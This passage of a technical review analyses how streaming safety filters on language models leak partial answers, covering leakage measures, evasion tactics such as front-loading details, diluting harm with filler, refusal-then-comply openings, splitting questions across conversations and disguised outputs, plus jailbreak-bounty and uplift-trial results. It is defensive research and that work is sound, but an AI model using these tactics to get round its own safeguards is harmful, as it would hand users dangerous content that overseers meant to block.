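The paper treats the episode as a flaw in the infrastructure, not in the classifier, and excludes it from its finding that no one discovered a universal jailbreak. That is a fair description of the classifier, but the effect on the user is the same whichever part failed. The paper concludes that red teaming should cover the deployed system as well as its classifier.

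In ordinary English, 128 tokens is about 96 words. The second sentence of the cake answer, which has nearly all the quantities, is 26 words long. If the filter flagged the answer at token 28, the fault would release the rest of the recipe and raise the score from 1 to 8. Even an 18-token delay would raise it to 6. The fault applied to all ten questions, so a participant could have collected up to 1,280 extra tokens.

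The truncation test could not have detected this fault, because the researchers cut the stored answers themselves. The test and the bounty also used different versions of the filters, so the 1.17% cannot be adjusted for the extra tokens. A more informative test would score each answer at several cuts, for example at the flag and then 20, 50 and 128 tokens later. If R(n) is the rubric score of the first n tokens, f is the flag and p is the pipeline delay, the delay reveals

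R(f + p) − R(f).

An operator could then see how much each extra token of delay reveals. In the cake answer, a two-token delay reveals the number of eggs if the flag comes at token 28, but nothing if it comes at token 12.

### Measuring what the reader learns

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measure how much the text changes the reader's beliefs about a forbidden question. A rubric, by contrast, describes only the text and doesn't account for what the reader already knew.

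Let q be the forbidden question, a* its correct answer and h everything the reader has gathered from the model. The reader gives the correct answer a probability p(a* | q) beforehand and p(a* | h, q) afterwards. A natural measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, but a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would then count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. In the first case the reader still has almost no idea. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply by the final belief:

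leakage = p(a* | h, q) × ln [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ].

With natural logarithms, the rise to 0.9 scores 1.98 and the rise to 0.009 scores 0.02.

For the cake, suppose the forbidden question is the oven temperature and there are four possible answers. The beliefs in the table are invented.

| Reader and fragment | Belief before | Belief after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, cut before the temperature | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
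| Novice, fragment mentions "a moderate oven" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Novice, fragment gives 180 degrees | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Experienced baker, fragment gives 180 degrees | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

The same words leak about twelve times as much information to the novice as to the baker. A vague hint gets partial credit, which it might not get under a rubric. A fragment with the wrong temperature would lower the reader's belief in the right one and produce a small negative score.

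Glukhov and colleagues used this measure to compare two ways of getting forbidden knowledge out of a guarded model. One splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts and combines the answers. The other, an existing method called PAIR, keeps rewriting a prompt until the model answers the forbidden question directly. The guarded model was Llama-3.1-70B, with filters on both requests and answers. A smaller language model served as the attacker and as a stand-in for the reader.

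The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers kept only those a safety filter flagged as unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry, and skipped any the small model could already answer with near certainty.

| Small model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Average flags per attack, biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
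| Mistral-7B | splitting the question | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 and 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 and 2.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | splitting the question | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 and 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 and 0.58 |

A reader whose confidence in the right answer rose from 25% to about 81% would score 0.95. Splitting the question leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry was not statistically significant. It also triggered the filters less than once per attack on average, even though a typical attack involved six exchanges. Each answer may be harmless by itself, so exposure could be zero in most of those exchanges even though the reader still learns something forbidden.

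Some of that gain may not come from the guarded model, because working through a problem in parts can help a language model answer it without another model's help. The comparison never had the small model answer its own sub-questions, so it cannot separate the two effects.

The measure is hard to apply outside a multiple-choice test. A question about an oven temperature has a short list of possible answers, but a request for a whole procedure has too many acceptable answers to list, and the definition requires knowing how strongly the reader believes each one. Someone also has to choose the reader, and the measured leakage would depend on that choice. An 8-billion-parameter model, for example, may answer chemistry questions better than most people but worse than a chemist. Picking the right option is also much easier than carrying out a procedure.

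### Adding up several answers

A streaming filter usually judges one conversation at a time, but a user can come back with more questions. Glukhov and colleagues try to limit the total leakage. Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any single answer, averaged over the responses the model might give, below a cap ε. Their theorem states that k answers from separate conversations leak at most

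kε + (a term for how much the answers depend on one another).

The second term is zero if the answers are independent once the truth is known, or if the truth determines them completely. Ten answers with a cap of 0.1 each would then leak at most 1.0 in total. To limit the total to 0.1, the operator would have to cap each answer at 0.01.

Even this limit seems too optimistic, because two facts can reveal much more together than separately. Suppose the secret is which type of cake a bakery sells. A reader thinks there is a 45% chance that the cake contains both butter and baking powder, a 45% chance that it contains neither, and a 5% chance of each alone. In fact it contains only butter. Learning either that it contains butter or that it has no baking powder, alone, raises the reader's belief in the right answer from 5% to 10%, while learning both raises it to 100%.

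In this example, the expected leakage is about 0.035 for each fact alone and 0.15 for both together. The truth determines the answers, so the second term is zero and the theorem's upper limit on the total is only 0.07. That limit would hold for ordinary mutual information, which counts changes in the reader's belief about every possible answer. Glukhov and colleagues count only the forbidden answers, and they seem to overlook that restriction in the last step of their proof.

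One proposed way to enforce a cap on leakage is to return the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is the cap, ε, divided by the leakage of the most revealing answer possible. If that answer would leak 1.0, the user gets a real reply one time in ten with a cap of 0.1, and one time in a hundred with a cap of 0.01. The average usefulness of the replies falls by the same factor for everyone whose questions go through this safeguard, including people with harmless reasons to ask.

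The operator would also need to know the most that any answer could reveal to any reader the safeguard is meant to cover. Nobody can practically calculate that for open-ended text, so Glukhov and colleagues' scheme is more useful for showing what a guarantee would require than as a safeguard to deploy.

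## Answers shaped to reveal more before the stop

The 117 harmful fragments in Anthropic's truncation test came from attacks that nobody had adjusted to the filter's timing. A user who knows that a filter is running has three broad ways to try to get more out of an answer before the filter stops it: put the important details first, spread the harmful content thinly through harmless text, or ask repeatedly and combine the pieces.

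All three can produce a leak, in which the filter stops the answer after the user has already received something useful. In a complete evasion, the filter never fires and the user receives the whole answer. A faster stop or a longer buffer limits a leak but has no effect on an evasion. Most published attack tests count evasions, so the evidence on leaks is mostly indirect.

### Putting the details first

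The invented cake answer opened with a sentence about egg temperature, so a user who received its first 14 tokens learned one of the nine details in the rubric. A front-loaded version might read: "Four eggs, 120 grams of sugar, 120 grams of flour, 180 degrees, 25 minutes." Those 14 tokens contain five of the nine details.

The filter may stop the second version sooner, though, because a bare list of quantities looks more like a recipe than a remark about fresh eggs does, so each token gives the filter more evidence. Front-loading therefore helps the user only if it increases the details per token by a larger factor than the evidence per token. Suppose ordinary recipe text supplies 0.5 nats of evidence per token and one detail every seven tokens. At one false alarm per million tokens, the filter needs about 13.8 nats under the change-detection bound, which takes about 28 tokens, and the user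 gets four details. If a denser version doubles both the details and the evidence per token, the filter needs about 14 tokens and the user still gets four details.

Fixed delays, however, don't shrink as the evidence gets stronger. If 20 tokens reach the user while a check is running, the user gets about three details from the ordinary text and six from the denser text. Front-loading therefore does the most damage in systems that check at long intervals or keep sending text after a flag. A hold-back buffer long enough to cover these delays would remove this part of the advantage.

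No published experiment appears to have measured front-loading directly. A test could arrange the same harmful content in two different orders, run both versions through a filter, and compare the rubric scores of the text released before each halt.

The existing figures on where harm begins don't cover answers that someone has deliberately shaped. Kelp's training treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless. To check this assumption, Li, Wu and colleagues had a language model find the first harmful word in each answer, and it fell within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of samples. In Lenin and colleagues' first training set, by contrast, nearly all unsafe answers were harmful from the first token. The two teams used different answers and measured different things, one the first harmful word and the other the start of the harmful span. If cake recipes were harmful, the harmful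 span in "To make this cake, beat four eggs" could start at token 1, while the first harmful word would be "eggs". A front-loaded answer would put the harm in the first ten tokens, which Kelp is trained to treat as harmless.

### Answers too short for the rule

An answer can also be just the key detail, such as "180 degrees". A rule that needs ten high scores cannot stop a two-token answer. Averaging can also miss a short run of high scores. If five tokens score +4 and the tokens around them score −4, a plain 16-token average never rises above −1.5, or a probability of about 0.18.

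HaloGuard's two-part rule avoids this problem because one very high score is enough to trigger the filter. Lenin and colleagues had set the base filter to fire on one score of at least 0.91 or three in a row of at least 0.86. The released English filter has a higher threshold for one token, 0.975, and a lower one for a short run, 0.70 for two tokens in a row.

The two thresholds came from a search over many combinations on the same six benchmarks used to report results. In a check for overfitting, choosing the thresholds on half of each benchmark and testing them on the other half lowered macro F1 only from 83.6 to 83.3. But very short harmful answers are rare in these benchmarks, so the check provides little evidence about whether 0.975 is the right threshold for them. It is unknown how often the filter catches a one-token answer.

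### Holding back the opening

Another defence is to delay the start of the answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, studied a monitor that scores the answer at a few checkpoints. They suggest holding back the first tokens until the first check, and rejecting requests in the most severe categories outright.

Their results show why the first check should not come too early. They measured five classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.04 on their data. The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, scored 0.885 on full answers and about 0.78 after 30% of the answer, but only about 0.05 on the request alone. For a 1,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second, waiting for 30% takes six seconds. The other four classifiers got most of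 their improvement from the first 10% of the answer, which would take two seconds.

Rejecting a request before answering it prevents any leak but blocks many harmless exchanges. When those four classifiers judged only the request, more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked had safe answers. Mishra and colleagues did not run the full monitor, so they have no figures for wrongful stops or exposure. An attacker could also, as they acknowledge, open with harmless text or delay the harm until after a checkpoint, so late checks are needed as well as early ones.

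With the sentence buffer that Yu and colleagues use, a front-loaded detail escapes only if the filter misses the sentence that contains it.

Forecasting could also help. *Predict, Don't React* trains a filter called StreamGuard to estimate from an unfinished answer whether harm will follow. Its 8-billion-parameter version reached a streaming F1 of 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, but F1 does not measure timing. If the first few tokens reveal the key detail, the filter has only the question to base its forecast on.

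A forecast of harm may be more useful for deciding when to hold text back than for deciding when to stop an answer. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes an experiment in which the filter scored 500 answer openings that were still harmless, and the guarded model then continued each one eight times. A separate classifier judged about 2% of the continuations unsafe in the lowest-scoring group and 43% in the highest. Stopping every answer in the highest group would therefore block more safe continuations than unsafe ones, but holding back the next sentence for a closer check would delay those users only briefly.

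### Spreading the harm thinly

Diluting harmful text with harmless text gives the filter weaker evidence. The table shows the shortest average delay at one false alarm per million tokens. It uses the invented filter from the change-detection example, which marks 10% of harmless tokens and 50% of harmful tokens as suspicious.

| Share of tokens that are harmful | Share marked suspicious | Evidence per token | Tokens before the flag | Harmful tokens among them |
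|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.51 nats | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.15 nats | 90 | 45 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.044 nats | 311 | 78 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.008 nats | 1,725 | 173 |

Halving the share of harmful tokens from 100% to 50% cuts the evidence per token by about 70%. The filter therefore takes more than three times as long to halt generation, and more harmful tokens get through in total. The drawback for the user is a much longer answer.

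These delays assume a rule tuned to the actual mix of harmful and harmless tokens, which an operator would not know in advance. When half the tokens are harmful, a CUSUM rule built for undiluted harm would take about 190 tokens to fire, compared with 90 for the tuned rule. When a quarter are harmful, its running total loses 0.15 nats per token on average and keeps falling back to zero, so the rule might never fire.

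A filter can also miss harmful content if it scores each chunk separately. Suppose an answer gives one of the nine cake details in each 50-token chunk. No single chunk is a recipe, but a filter that scores the whole answer so far can detect that the chunks together make up a recipe.

The same weakness appears in the filtering of human chat. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined how users of the gaming platform responded when its filter masked their messages. In the reviewed sample, users most often evaded the filter by splitting a message across several consecutive lines, because it judged each line separately.

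But reading everything together can make a small harmful passage harder to find. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences in a prompt fixed and added harmless ones. As the prompt grew, the language models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they flagged were harmless. The models could still roughly estimate how much of the text was harmful.

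Screening text in smaller segments works better against this kind of padding. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested safeguards on harmful passages that users had wrapped in harmless text. With the most resistant safeguard, the rate of harmful responses was below 5.3% when it screened each input whole and below 1.1% when it screened smaller segments. Both experiments concern text given to a model, so the effects may differ in size for answers that are still being written.

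A filter that uses both long and short contexts could cover both cases, but it would need more computation and have more chances to raise a false alarm.

Filters that read a model's internal activations may also have a problem with timing, because the activations can lag behind the output. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tested this by changing the request partway through 360 videos, including 120 control videos where the new request was also harmless. Viewers would have seen an average of 10.93 harmful frames with no defence, 6.63 with the paper's policy for choosing which chunks to check, and 1.48 when a video model checked every chunk. According to the paper, the generator's stored computations still reflected the harmless opening, so the picture changed before the internal state did. Whether text models show a similar lag is an open question.

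### HaloGuard's known evasions

An earlier version of HaloGuard 2.0 had two known weaknesses. It could miss a harmful answer entirely if an attacker made the answer open with one sentence of refusal or put the harmful part after a long stretch of harmless filler. Lenin and colleagues responded to the first weakness by training on answers that refuse and then comply.

They dealt with the second by changing how the filter reads long answers. It was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, so for longer answers it now scores two windows, one from the start and one from the end. This way it can catch harm at the beginning as well as harm that follows long filler. Where the windows overlap, it uses the higher score for each token.

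Together the windows cover about twice the training length, so they miss the middle of a finished answer longer than that. A live answer has no end yet, so the second window would have to follow the newest token and would cover the middle as the model writes it. Even so, two details that are harmful only in combination could fall in separate windows.

Lenin and colleagues report no success rates for either evasion before or after the changes, but they describe a weekly routine for finding new evasions. Outside testers attack the system for four days, and the developers spend the next three retraining the filters on successful attacks. For each attack on the output filter, a person marks where the harm begins, and the training set also includes a matching harmless answer to the same request. The routine tracks harm that appears late in an answer, refusals followed by compliance, and changes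 of format, such as encoded text or another language.

### Scattered and disguised content

Cunningham and colleagues tested how well Anthropic's filters resist scattered and disguised content. The earlier design had one classifier for the request and another that received only the answer. Some attacks got past the request classifier by scattering a forbidden question through harmless material for the model to reassemble. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the request.

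The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. They then invited testers to try to get past it and obtain answers to eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the rubric score of an unrestricted model.

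| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Production system, with an activation-based first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

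The discovery rate fell by about half when the classifier saw the request and answer together, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. The exchange classifier was also larger than the answer classifier it replaced, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

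Testers also took longer to find a comparable attack on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks on the first system answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find. No single attack in the bounty programme answered all of the programme's questions in about as much detail as an unrestricted model would, but expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing on the production system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Because they found only one vulnerability, the lower discovery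 rate could easily be luck. The production system refused only 0.05% of ordinary production queries.

For the later tests, Cunningham and colleagues also raised the maximum reward, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers the old questions and rubrics for practice. These changes probably made the testers more effective, which would make the later systems' results more impressive.

None of these figures measures how much content leaks before the filter stops an answer. An attack that drew two details from every answer before the filter stopped the output would probably not count as a vulnerability. Leaks may still matter here, because Cunningham and colleagues found that scattered requests often became detectable only after the model had started to answer. The exchange classifier reads that answer in batches of tokens, so some of the reassembled content could reach the user even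 when the classifier successfully stops the answer.

Disguise also makes the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half. The difference concerns Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

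Some requests imply a harm without naming it, so they need no elaborate disguise. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, a filter blocked 97.9% of unsafe requests from an existing benchmark but only 21.8% of 509 requests written to imply the harm. It also blocked 20.8% of plainly harmless requests on risky subjects, so it could barely distinguish these from the requests that implied harm. Retraining on similar examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

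### Combining fragments from repeated requests

A filter that stops every harmful answer can still leak a lot if the user keeps asking. Suppose each stopped answer reveals a random share s of a rubric. After n answers, the expected share revealed is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If each fragment reveals one-sixth of the rubric (s = 1/6), five answers reveal about 60% of it and ten reveal about 84%. This assumes every detail is equally likely to appear in each fragment, but real fragments overlap more. Answers to the same question tend to start similarly, and the filter is likely to stop them at similar points. For example, if it always stops a cake recipe before the oven temperature, asking again will not reveal the temperature.

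The table compares random fragments with two kinds of overlap. Each fragment shows two details from a 12-item rubric.

| Stopped answers | Random details from the whole rubric | Random details from the first four items | The same two details every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 60% | 32% | 17% |
| 10 | 84% | 33% | 17% |

A user could exceed the random figures by asking about different parts of the procedure, because the fragments could overlap less than random ones. The place where an answer stops may also hint at what triggered the filter, much as the masked messages on Roblox helped users adjust their wording.

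Account-level monitoring looks for this pattern by combining evidence from all of a user's conversations. Even a count of stopped answers can be informative. To estimate how many queries came from genuine attackers, Cunningham and colleagues counted only users for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries, a threshold 100 times the production system's refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

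Counting stops can also single out the wrong people. Suppose a filter wrongly stops one in 1,000 harmless answers, and the operator reviews any account with at least five stops in 50 answers. If false alarms are independent, a typical user has about a 1 in 500 million chance of being reviewed. For a nurse whose work raises the false-alarm rate to 9 in 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 11,000. Repeated stops are therefore a better reason for human review than for an automatic ban.

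Counting flags works poorly when each request looks harmless by itself. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested attackers who split a harmful task into smaller questions and also had access to weaker models. Splitting the task worked better than the leading single-conversation jailbreaks. The paper's defence, a monitor that looked for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations, reduced misuse, but attackers who split the task could still often get past it.

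*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines this kind of harm as a set of messages that together amount to a harmful request. In its harder test, every other request is harmless and unrelated to the task, which is again dilution, but across a whole conversation. When the model is an agent, a monitor may get an earlier warning, because the agent often does something harmful, such as accessing credentials, several requests before it completes the larger task.

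Monitoring works better when the repeated requests follow a recognisable pattern. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studied automated attacks that reconstruct a chatbot's hidden instructions from its replies to a series of queries. Without a defence, the reconstructions had exact-match scores of 0.73 to 0.95. The paper's defence monitored queries for the progression typical of such attacks and answered suspicious ones with the same fixed refusal, so the attacker got no new text to work with. With the defence, the semantic similarity between the reconstructions and the real instructions stayed between 0.02 and 0.25. However, someone piecing together a procedure can ask about it in many more ways than an attacker can ask about a single fixed text like hidden instructions.

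An operator can combine only the requests it can link. A user can divide the questions among several accounts or send some to another company's model.

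## Whether part of a dangerous answer helps anyone

Buffers, stricter thresholds and account monitoring all have drawbacks, so an operator has to decide how much leaked text is worth preventing. That depends on uplift, which is how much the model's help raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task. A fragment that scores well on a rubric gives no uplift if the reader could have found the same details in a library or can't act on them.

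### The argument that small leaks are tolerable

Sharma and colleagues describe three conditions that they believe a model must meet to give a non-expert significant uplift towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon:

- The person can reliably get accurate information, because non-experts usually can't verify scientific claims themselves.
- The model helps with the vast majority of the separate questions on which the person needs guidance.
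- The answers are highly detailed, correct and specific.

They use these conditions to explain why they focus on universal jailbreaks, which satisfy all three. They don't claim that small leaks are harmless, but that claim follows easily from their conditions. A weapons project has many steps, and a novice needs help with most of them. If a filter stops every harmful answer after a few dozen tokens, the novice gets only the incomplete openings of answers and can't check them. These openings meet none of the conditions, so they give little uplift.

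Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. Someone with a 90% chance at each step has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of completing the project. If they don't understand three of the steps and have only a 30% chance at each, the figure falls to 0.9⁷ × 0.3³, or about 1%. Getting back to 35% requires help with all three.

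But the arithmetic is also a reason to worry about small leaks. Suppose one leaked fragment fully explains one of the difficult steps and raises the chance of success at that step from 30% to 90%.

| Difficult steps before the leak | Chance of completing the project | Chance after the leak | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 11.6% | 7.7 |
| 1 | 11.6% | 34.9% | 23.2 |

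The fragment triples the chance of success in every row, but the reader with one difficult step gains nine times as many percentage points as the reader with three. Even a gain of 2.6 points would mean two or three more successes among 100 determined novices, which would matter if the project could kill thousands of people. So the number of steps alone can't justify tolerating leaks. It must also be true that fragments rarely contain the whole missing detail, or that the reader can't rely on it.

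The calculation assumes that the person gets only one try at each step. With five tries, a 30% chance becomes 83% and a 90% chance becomes a near certainty, so the novice with three difficult steps completes the project about 58% of the time without any leak. A leak that fills one gap raises this to about 69%. The gain is about 12 percentage points, compared with 2.6 with one try, although the leak now multiplies the chance of success by 1.2 instead of 3. Retries make the project much more dangerous even without a leak, and they can also increase how much a leak adds, provided the person can tell when a step has failed and is able to repeat it.

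### Readers who need only one detail

The threat model covers novices, but a trained reader may need much less of the answer. A professional baker whose sponge keeps collapsing might need only the oven temperature, which is two or three tokens. Such a reader can do most of the steps without the model and can often judge whether the detail is plausible.

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. This is uncertain because most of the trials so far have recruited people with little or no relevant experience.

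Readers can also combine a fragment with public sources. The availability of those sources reduces the value of many leaks, because uplift is only what the model adds to them. A leaked sentence that appears in every textbook provides no uplift. But a fragment can help a reader find the right sources. The word "génoise" contains no instructions, but someone who searches for it will find complete recipes for a classic sponge.

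*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. It compared novices with and without access to language models. Access improved performance on seven of eight sets of digital biology tasks. The exception was a long design task for which the researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the key method. Novices with language models scored 0.534 on that task and those without scored 0.582, a difference that could easily be chance.

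Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper meant people only had to read about the method, not search for it. If they are right, part of a model's value to a novice is finding the right source, and a paper's title fits into 20 tokens. One task is limited evidence for this, particularly because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some of the models refused to help.

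### Whether the reader can trust a fragment

The best reply to these objections is that a fragment is hard to check. It may be wrong, or it may omit a condition that would have come in the next sentence. Some jailbreaks also make the model much less accurate. A reader who acts on a bad fragment can end up worse off than one who never saw it.

In the earlier example of a novice facing three difficult steps, a correct fragment might raise the chance of success at one step to 90%, while a wrong fragment might lower it to zero. If the fragment has a 45% chance of being correct and the novice can't tell whether it is, the chance of success at that step becomes 0.45 × 0.9, or about 41%. The chance of completing the project then rises from 1.3% to 1.7%, compared with 3.9% for a fragment known to be correct. If fewer than one in three fragments is correct, the novice does better to ignore them.

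The 45% comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, although the setting was different. Novices with language models who claimed to be 100% confident in an answer averaged about 45% accuracy. Most of them (83.1%) tried to verify the models' output at least once. The questions were very difficult, and people without language models were even more overconfident, averaging about 35% accuracy when they claimed the same confidence. Still, a novice's confidence in a leaked detail seems to be a poor guide to whether it is right.

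A leaked detail is more useful if the reader can quickly check whether it is correct. Trying a password takes seconds, while testing an oven temperature takes an hour and some ingredients. A laboratory procedure can take weeks, and if it fails there may be a dozen possible reasons, most of them unrelated to the leaked detail. The difficulty of checking therefore protects well against leaks about long physical procedures, but very little against leaks that a computer can test.

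The filter estimates whether text is dangerous, not whether it is accurate, so a halt doesn't show that the fragment is correct, though a reader might assume that nobody would block a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that outright refusals often work less well than plausible but misleading answers, because users recognise a refusal and look for another route. A halt in mid-sentence is just as easy to recognise. But a system that gave false answers whenever its filter fired would also mislead nurses and students it had flagged by mistake, and they would have no way of knowing.

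### Harms that need no further steps

Sharma and colleagues wrote their conditions for weapons that take many steps to make. Some other harms are complete once the text is on the screen. For example, a single answer can reveal a private home address in about a dozen tokens. The reader needs no training to use it, and stopping the stream afterwards doesn't take it back.

Part of an answer about a method of self-harm can be enough to cause harm, because the reader may already have the means and not need the later steps. Stopping midway also cuts off any supportive message that would have followed. A service that holds the text back can instead replace the whole passage with an offer of help before the person reads any of it.

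Cyber attacks fall somewhere in between. A leaked access key or a single working command can be enough, and the attacker finds out immediately whether it works. Other attacks need several stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July, describes improvements in finding software vulnerabilities but says the model is substantially behind the company's Mythos 5 at exploiting them. If even a strong model can find a flaw without being able to exploit it, a leaked description of a flaw isn't yet an attack. But an attacker can pass that description to another model or a software tool, and retrying takes little effort. The need for further steps is therefore weaker protection when a program can carry them out.

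### A laboratory trial with complete answers

The other main reply to the worry about fragments is that causing harm also takes hands-on skill, which one large experiment has studied. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory for up to eight weeks. Their five tasks together modeled how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus.

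The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safety classifiers were off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

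The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them. Nine successes are too few for the difference to mean much. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made people much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

However, the group with access to models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. That group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

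After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the whole sequence of three core tasks was only 1.32, also with a wide interval, well below the almost 3 that multiplying 1.4 across the tasks would give.

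The participants' experience helps explain why good answers weren't enough. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because handling cells is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph. The models were also unreliable on the cloning task, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. The reliability condition failed here even though no filter interrupted the answers.

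For novices doing laboratory work, this is the best evidence that small leaks are tolerable. If eight weeks of complete, unfiltered answers gave only a modest benefit, a few interrupted openings should give less. That inference doesn't extend very far, however:

- The trial ended in August 2025, and the models available now are considerably stronger. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating the result as a worst case.
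- The trial was too small for what happened. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.
- Complete answers give little benefit to someone who lacks the skill to use them, but the same may not be true of a skilled person with one gap. Prior biology experience made no clear difference to the models' effect on growing cells, but almost everyone was a novice, so the comparison says little about experts.
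- The laboratory was already equipped, and participants did the tasks separately. A real project would also require them to obtain the materials and join the steps together.

Even a large uplift in laboratory skill might not raise the risk of an attack proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion, not measurement, and forecasters had overestimated success rates in the original trial, expecting 12% without models and 27% with them.

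### Trials on digital tasks and written plans

Uplift looks much larger when the task can be completed on a computer. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Language models raised their average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper summarises this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

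Many of these tasks had short answers, so a fragment could contain everything the person needed. But answering a test question correctly is much easier than building a weapon. The same study reports that 89.6% of participants with language models had little difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts people whose written responses gave no sign of difficulty.

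A later trial comes closer to the case of a reader who already has most of what is needed. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for simulated attacks. One group planned with only a search engine, another had an unreleased language model from the start, and a third planned without the model, then used it to revise the plan on a second day. The design let the researchers estimate how much the model helped people both create a plan and improve an existing one.

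Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. After the developers added safeguards for that area, a repeat test showed no material improvement.

A detailed, competent answer doesn't necessarily help people who could get equally far without it, so judging harm from the text alone can mislead. Experts rated the instruction in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as expert-level or better, yet those plans showed no technical uplift over plans made with a search engine.

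The results for revised plans are of limited help here. Everyone who revised a plan had the model, and no comparison group had a second day with just a search engine, so some of the apparent uplift could come from the extra time. The model also helped participants with the whole plan, which is much more help than one leaked detail would give. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are experts' predictions, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

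### The missing trial

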